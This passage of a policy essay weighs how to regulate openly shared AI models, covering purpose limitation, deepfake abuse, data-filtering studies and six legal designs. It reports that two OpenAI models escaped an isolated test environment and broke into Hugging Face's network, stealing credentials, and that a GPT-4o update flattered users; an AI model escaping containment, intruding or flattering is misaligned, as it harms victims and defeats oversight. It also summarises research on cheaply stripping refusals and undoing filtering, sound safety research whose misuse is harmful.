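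Cripps' *Foreword and summary*, from a British law firm, similarly objects to existing law, arguing that developers can't specify how a generative model will use personal data because users' requests are unpredictable. It proposes that developers instead explain clearly what the model can do. Regulators still expect developers to specify a purpose. The ICO's *Purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle*, from the British data protection regulator, requires separate, specific purposes for training a model and for deploying it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, apply purpose limitation to developers who collect training data from the web. These rules hold developers to the purposes they chose for their own work with the data, but don't restrict the finished model to the purposes for which people wrote the web pages.

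Ruschemeier told heise that large technology companies should train models only on data whose origin they know and can prove. That statement accepts the burden of the rule but doesn't explain what purpose a general model would have. A lawmaker could instead set a purpose for each product built on the model, but even a product's purpose can be unclear. MLex's *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* asks whether all of ChatGPT would become high-risk if OpenAI let only a few clients use it to screen CVs. The objection therefore still applies to general models, which include many of the most popular models on the platforms.

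Developers could also get around the rule by choosing a broad purpose, such as "improving health". The GDPR already requires specific purposes. In *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, Funta and Kohlenz (2026) doubt that "machine learning" is specific enough, because people can't foresee from it what will happen to their data. But the GDPR tolerates the broad consent that patients often give to future medical research.

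Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that a regulator, not only the developer, should decide a model's purpose. They reject the GDPR's compatibility test, which considers the link between the original and new purposes, the setting in which the organisation collected the data, the data's sensitivity, the consequences for people and any safeguards. Reusing depression research for recruitment would fail most of these criteria, but companies apply the test to themselves, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think it allows too much. They prefer specific lists like those for health data.

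Such a list largely answers the objection for the uses it covers. If the law forbids screening job applicants with a model trained on patients' data, no wording on a consent form can permit it. Unlisted uses would still depend on judgement. Lawmakers can also use lists to loosen the rule. Britain did this in a 2025 law that added purposes that count as compatible with the original one, as described in RPC's *ICO publishes updated purpose limitation guidance* (2026).

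The objection that nobody would notice most breaches is harder to answer. The proposal helps with companies that sell their products openly. A regulator inspecting the hiring tool could demand proof of where its model came from, and the software company would be in breach if it had none. But an employer with some technical skill could download the depression model and run it privately on recorded interviews. Neither the hospital nor the platform would see this, and rejected applicants would not know that the model had been used.

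Ruschemeier concedes in the heise interview that datasets are much harder to regulate than models, because any restriction on freedom needs a justification and one can't generally show that anonymous data will cause harm. She considers models easier to control because they require a certain infrastructure. Training the largest models does require it, but anyone can copy a finished model, and a small depression model would run on a laptop.

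Hosted access would let the hospital monitor requests, which makes it the proposal's best answer to hidden misuse, but it means not publishing the weights. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that their rule would make open sharing ethically acceptable and would not stop people from publishing models freely. That is true of low-risk models, but any good language model can assess a CV, so developers might have to register nearly all of them and wait for permission to publish. If only 1% of the roughly 6,500 repositories that Hugging Face gains each day needed permission, regulators would have to make about 65 decisions a day. Detecting misuse of weights that are already public remains an unsolved problem.

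Some researchers worry that purpose limitation would prevent unplanned discoveries. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would keep the GDPR's existing privileges for scientific research, as long as the resulting models also stay in research. They expect people to give more data if they can trust that it won't reach insurers, but none of these sources measures whether people would give more. A researcher writing for HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, found that purpose limitation does not obstruct innovation, because organisations have room to adapt the requirements to their own projects.

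Requiring every new purpose to be identical to the original would rule out acceptable reuse. The hospital would probably not train its depression model from scratch. It might start with a general speech model trained on audiobooks, whose readers recorded them to entertain people. A strict rule would forbid this. It could also stop the hospital from giving its model to a manufacturer of diagnostic equipment, although many of the volunteers would presumably welcome that. A compatibility test with a list of prohibited purposes would allow both uses and still forbid the hiring tool.

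## Designing regulation that keeps open sharing possible

Every rule about shared models also affects people who use them lawfully. Lawmakers therefore need to know what benefits open sharing provides and how much each possible rule would put those benefits at risk.

### What open sharing provides

Outside researchers can read a downloaded model's weights, retrain it and repeat each other's tests on an identical copy, which developers would rarely allow on their own servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the best of its time. Openness also produces much of the evidence against open models. For example, outsiders could measure how cheaply someone can remove GLM-5.3's refusals because they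 had its weights.

Open models also compete with closed ones. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, came close to the performance of the leading American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic accepts that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses, even though it sells only closed models and has an interest in denying this. None of these sources measures the effect on prices.

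A third benefit is privacy. A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send its records to another company. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, says open models remain important for professional uses such as sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face needed that privacy in July 2026, when an AI system broke into its network. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the platform's data-processing software to run its own code. The attacker then stole passwords and access keys and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models, datasets or apps.

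Investigators first sent a log of more than 17,000 actions to leading commercial models for analysis. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers. It reports that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that none of the stolen credentials in the log left its network.

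On 21 July, OpenAI announced that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, had carried out the attack on Hugging Face (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). The models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company could not have defended itself with a commercial service (Stan, 2026, *American models broke into Hugging Face*). Stan notes that such arguments suit a company whose business is hosting open models.

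The case is good evidence that some defenders need a capable model they can run themselves. It also shows that keeping weights private does not make a model safe. But a provider of closed models could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance and relaxing its safeguards for them. Hugging Face also wrote that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Few victims could run GLM-5.2 themselves, as Hugging Face did. The model has about 753 billion weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). At two bytes each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, and running the model takes several expensive processors.

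Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which never built a complete exploit in Anthropic's tests, though its successor, GLM-5.3, did. A law that restricted only models able to build exploits would still have let Hugging Face use GLM-5.2.

### The open letter and its critics

Eight days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, technology companies published an open letter against restricting open models. They were responding to the release of Kimi K3 and to reports that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open models. More than 270 organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI, GitHub and Hugging Face, had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

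The signatories argue that open weights give small companies and universities access to advanced AI, keep markets competitive and let customers control their own data. They concede that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that many outside researchers will find flaws that a single company would miss. They ask the government to pay for computing and shared datasets, to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on demonstrated harm.

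Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied that he had never wanted a ban on open models. He thinks it would be pointless to ban American companies from using Chinese models, because criminals are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory pre-release tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable models made by start-ups and universities.

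He disagrees with the signatories mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that in biology an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic's customers might switch to free models. An investment manager quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* estimates that seven companies provide about 70% of Nvidia's revenue, and thinks Nvidia wants cheaper models so that more buyers can spend their money on chips.

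The argument that open models help defenders is stronger for some harms than for others. A company can use a model to find and repair a flaw before a criminal exploits it, so wide access may improve security even if it also helps attackers. But a schoolgirl gains no protection from having the same image editor as the boy who uses it to make a fake nude image of her. The signatories discuss cyberattacks but not sexual images, where the case for leaving open models unrestricted is much weaker.

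### How a few developers shape misuse

A developer can protect a downloadable model only by changing its weights, since users can switch off a separate filter. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) investigated whether developers' choices about such protection affect how people use a model in *Video Deepfake Abuse*. For each of the ten most popular families of open video models, they counted search results on Civitai, on an archive of Civitai's models and in six Reddit forums.

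A few model families dominated the explicit results. In the Reddit forums, Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion together accounted for 86% of explicit results but 40% of ordinary ones. Search results are a rough measure, and most explicit videos may not show real people, so these figures are better evidence about pornography than about abuse. Still, they suggest that a regulator could reach much of the supply through a few companies.

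The developers published little about preventing such use. Five of the ten licences mentioned non-consensual imagery. Only Alibaba's technical report mentioned removing explicit material from the training data, in one sentence, and the removal evidently did not prevent such use. No developer reported testing what its model could do after fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten and got one short reply.

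Stability AI's image models provide the best comparison. The company trained version 1 of Stable Diffusion on lightly filtered web pictures, removed adult pictures from the training data for version 2, and appears to have included them again for the next version, SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues counted the derivatives of each version on Civitai.

| Model | Explicit derivatives | Explicit derivatives per harmless one |
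|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 (filtered) | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The fall from 37,075 to 186 harmful derivatives overstates the effect of filtering. The ratios imply about 76,000 harmless derivatives of version 1 and only about 900 of version 2, so most people avoided version 2 whatever their purpose. Users complained online that it was poor at drawing celebrities and imitating artists, as well as at nudity. The ratio of harmful to harmless derivatives is a fairer measure, and it fell by more than half.

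Version 1 was still available, so people who disliked the filtered model could keep using the old one. Stability AI therefore lost users without stopping anyone from generating the content that filtering was meant to prevent. A company in that position has good reason to stop filtering, which is an argument for a rule that binds all developers of such models at once.

### How long protection survives fine-tuning

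In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough test of filtering training data for language models. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. A program searched each training document for listed terms. If it found at least two, it either removed the document or passed it to a classifier for a closer look, depending on the version of the filter. The strictest version removed about 8% of documents. The version with a classifier took less than 1% as much computing as training.

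The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on the dangerous topics. The researchers then simulated an attack by retraining the filtered models on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material. After 10,000 rounds of adjustment, the models still had not caught up with the unfiltered one on those topics, whereas a few hundred rounds or fewer usually undo safeguards that developers add after the main training.

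O'Brien and colleagues also found limits to filtering. A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone pastes into the conversation. Filtering works for detailed scientific knowledge but apparently not for general tendencies, such as writing insults or complying with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost any text. Casper and colleagues add that it is unclear whether filtering can keep a model from helping with hacking, because attackers and defenders need nearly the same knowledge.

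Three studies from late 2026 make the protection look weaker:

- **Cost.** Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 of computing. They also removed virus proteins from the training data of models that predict how proteins behave, and restored the lost ability for at most about $80.
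- **Measurement.** Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested the *Deep Ignorance* models. After a cheap change that left the filtered model's answers the same, it learned the missing material about as fast as the unfiltered model had. They ran only short attacks, but the result suggests that the original test overstated the protection.
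- **A stronger method.** Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text and also regularly pushed the model away from medical knowledge during training. With about a billion weights, their model needed 20 times as much retraining as a merely filtered one to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

The last result is less impressive in absolute terms. The retraining took 2.1 million tokens, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ calculations by the usual rule of six calculations per weight per token. One data-centre chip could do that in roughly half a minute. A larger model would take longer to retrain, and the method's advantage grew with model size in the tests, but nobody has shown that the method works on a model large enough to be dangerous.

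Computing is therefore a small obstacle, and the remaining one is finding the right training material. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the research dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and that an attacker would need more dangerous material. The difficulty of getting it could stop an amateur with no scientific training, but it offers little protection when the material is nude pictures or virus proteins, which anyone can download in bulk.

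An attacker who retrains a model to undo the developer's filtering can post the result, so others don't have to repeat the work. The filtering works much better if platforms find and remove these retrained versions.

Developers can also release a model in stages, first on their own servers and later as a download, so that they discover misuse while they can still correct it. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after finding that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm, but could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, which people had downloaded millions of times. Developers may be able to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model during training, delete that part from the public version and give the full model only to trusted users. Amodei calls this research promising.

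### Six designs for a law

Lawmakers can attach duties to platforms, uploaders or developers, and at different moments. Most existing laws combine several of the six designs below.

| Design | Harm it would reduce | Lawful use it would cost | How people would evade it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties triggered by notice | Continued use of reported models and apps | Satire and fan art that somebody wrongly reports | Posting an altered copy under a new name | Victims, and regulators where the platform has an office |
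| Duties scaled to platform size | Common abuse on the largest sites | Some harmless models that automatic checks block | Moving to a small site | One central regulator |
| Bans by intended purpose | Undressing tools and adapters made for abuse | Very little | Bland descriptions, or an added harmless function | Police and prosecutors |
| Bans by capability without safeguards | Abuse of general image editors | Editors whose makers can't build a filter | Running the model at home | A regulator with testing software |
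| Duties on developers before release | Harm from unmodified models | Quick releases, and subjects that filtering removes | Retraining, or releasing from abroad | A national testing institute |
| Limits on releasing the most capable weights | Cyber and biological attacks by people with few resources | Independent research and local defence | Foreign releases, theft of the weights | A national authority, with foreign cooperation |

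None of the six would reliably stop an insurer from reusing a hospital's model, which takes the separate rules on purpose limitation.

Requiring platforms to remove harmful models once they are reported burdens lawful users the least and should be part of any law, but it always depends on somebody finding the model first. A ban on models made for a harmful purpose can apply from the moment of upload. Such a ban affects few lawful users, because hardly anyone has a lawful need for a tool built to undress people in images without their consent. The ban is harder to evade if the law lets courts consider the training images and the uploader's other files as well as the model's description.

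A ban based on what a model can do covers the image editors that abusers use, but the law has to specify which safeguards are enough. Kamachee and colleagues report that Arkansas, for example, lets its attorney general sue the maker of an image generator that people used for deepfakes if the generator lacked "reasonable safeguards". A filter on requests and results is reasonable for a hosted app, since users can't remove it. But users can remove any safeguard from a model they download, so a strict reading of the law would ban every good downloadable image model.

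A workable standard would require developers to test their models after tampering with them. The developer would spend a fixed sum, say $1,000, trying to restore the forbidden ability, and would have to show either that this failed or that the model added little to what people could already do. This is much more informative than testing a model with its refusals intact, because a stranger can cheaply remove them. It would also expose weak filtering of training data, although the *Deep Ignorance* retest shows that the tester must try several kinds of attack.

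Opponents of such tests fear delay. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, calls the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicts long queues for approval and an advantage for China, according to Fortune (2026). He would be right if the duty covered every upload, but a testing institute might have to test only a few dozen models a year if the duty were limited to original models near the frontier. The law could also give the institute a deadline, after which the developer may publish.

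Testing reduces harm only if a bad result has consequences, and Amodei does not explain in his reply what should happen to an open model that fails. The obvious answer is to keep the weights private, the last design in the table. The argument for this is that a government can later allow a release it wrongly delayed, but nobody can take back the copies of a model it wrongly allowed. The argument against it is that researchers and defenders would lose access to the model too. Mishcon de Reya considers the cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't keep sophisticated attackers from advanced tools.

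A temporary limit fits this evidence better than a permanent one. Defenders made good use of the five months between Claude Mythos Preview and a comparable open model. A law could require a similar delay before anyone publishes the weights of a model that can build exploits, and end the delay once defenders have had time to repair the most important software. A delay of months would be of little use against biological weapons, so a longer limit might be justified if testing showed a serious danger.

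Lawmakers have no comparable reason to wait for more evidence before acting on abusive sexual images. Banning tools built to make them and requiring filters on hosted image editors would address most of the abuse by people with little skill, while leaving general models available for download.

### Whether users would move elsewhere

People can respond to any of these rules by moving to a host that ignores them, as some of Civitai's users did after its ban. Kamachee and colleagues reject the claim that this makes safeguards useless, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They cite research on film and music piracy, in which removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though the copies were still online. The comparison is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, whereas someone who wants a nude picture of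 a classmate has no lawful substitute and may search harder. But many of these abusers are teenagers with few technical skills, who are the most likely to give up.

A filter can still reduce abuse if some users move to another site. Suppose 1,000 people a month use a platform's apps to make fake nude pictures of someone. After the platform adds a filter, 300 of them move to an unmoderated site and the rest stop. Abuse falls by 70% if those 300 make as many pictures as before. They would each have to make more than three times as many to cancel the reduction.

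Displacement is a bigger problem for limits on powerful language models, because a single determined group can do great damage and will search for the weights. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, more than any other country's, according to Stan. If a rule required only American developers to withhold their best weights, lawful users would switch to Chinese models and attackers could do the same. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons, since a pandemic would harm it too.

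Until then, a national limit works only for as long as no foreign developer has published an equally capable model. Recently that has been a matter of months, which can still help if defenders use the time. If a law then banned American platforms from hosting the foreign model, it would mainly hinder small companies trying to defend themselves, since attackers could still get the model elsewhere.

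### Small platforms and volunteer uploaders

Rules that large companies can easily follow may drive small ones out of a market or a country. Civitai gave the cost of compliance as its reason for blocking British users. Kamachee and colleagues warn that some measures, such as releasing a model in stages, are harder for small developers and universities, which may not have the servers to host it first.

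It is better to divide duties by type than to scale them all to a platform's size. Scaling them all would ease the burden on small platforms, but it would leave a gap, because a small site can host many undressing apps. Audits, risk reports and formal appeals take staff, so a law can reserve them for large platforms. A filter on a hosted image editor is mostly software, and a site that can afford to run the editor can also afford the filter. A regulator could publish a free testing tool, similar to the prototype that AI Forensics built, and maintain the list of known abuse models so that a platform with five employees doesn't have to.

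Volunteers need even lighter duties. If each of Hugging Face's 6,500 daily uploads required a half-hour risk assessment, uploaders would spend 3,250 hours a day on them, equal to the full-time work of about 400 people. Most would be assessing a compressed copy or slightly changed version of a model that someone else had already assessed. The law could instead require a full assessment only from the original developer. Later uploaders would just have to name the parent model and note any changes they had made.

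Penalties should follow the same division. Someone who forgets to name a parent model should get a notice and a chance to correct the page before any fine. The law can punish someone who builds an adapter to generate nude images of a classmate on the first upload, without a warning. Uploaders who remove the safeguards from a powerful model are the difficult case, because they may be hobbyists annoyed by refusals, but their files may still help someone attack a hospital. The law can provide for a short published list, based on pre-release tests, of original models that nobody may republish with the safeguards removed. Uploaders would then know in advance whether their version was allowed, and people modifying any of the other three million models could ignore the list.
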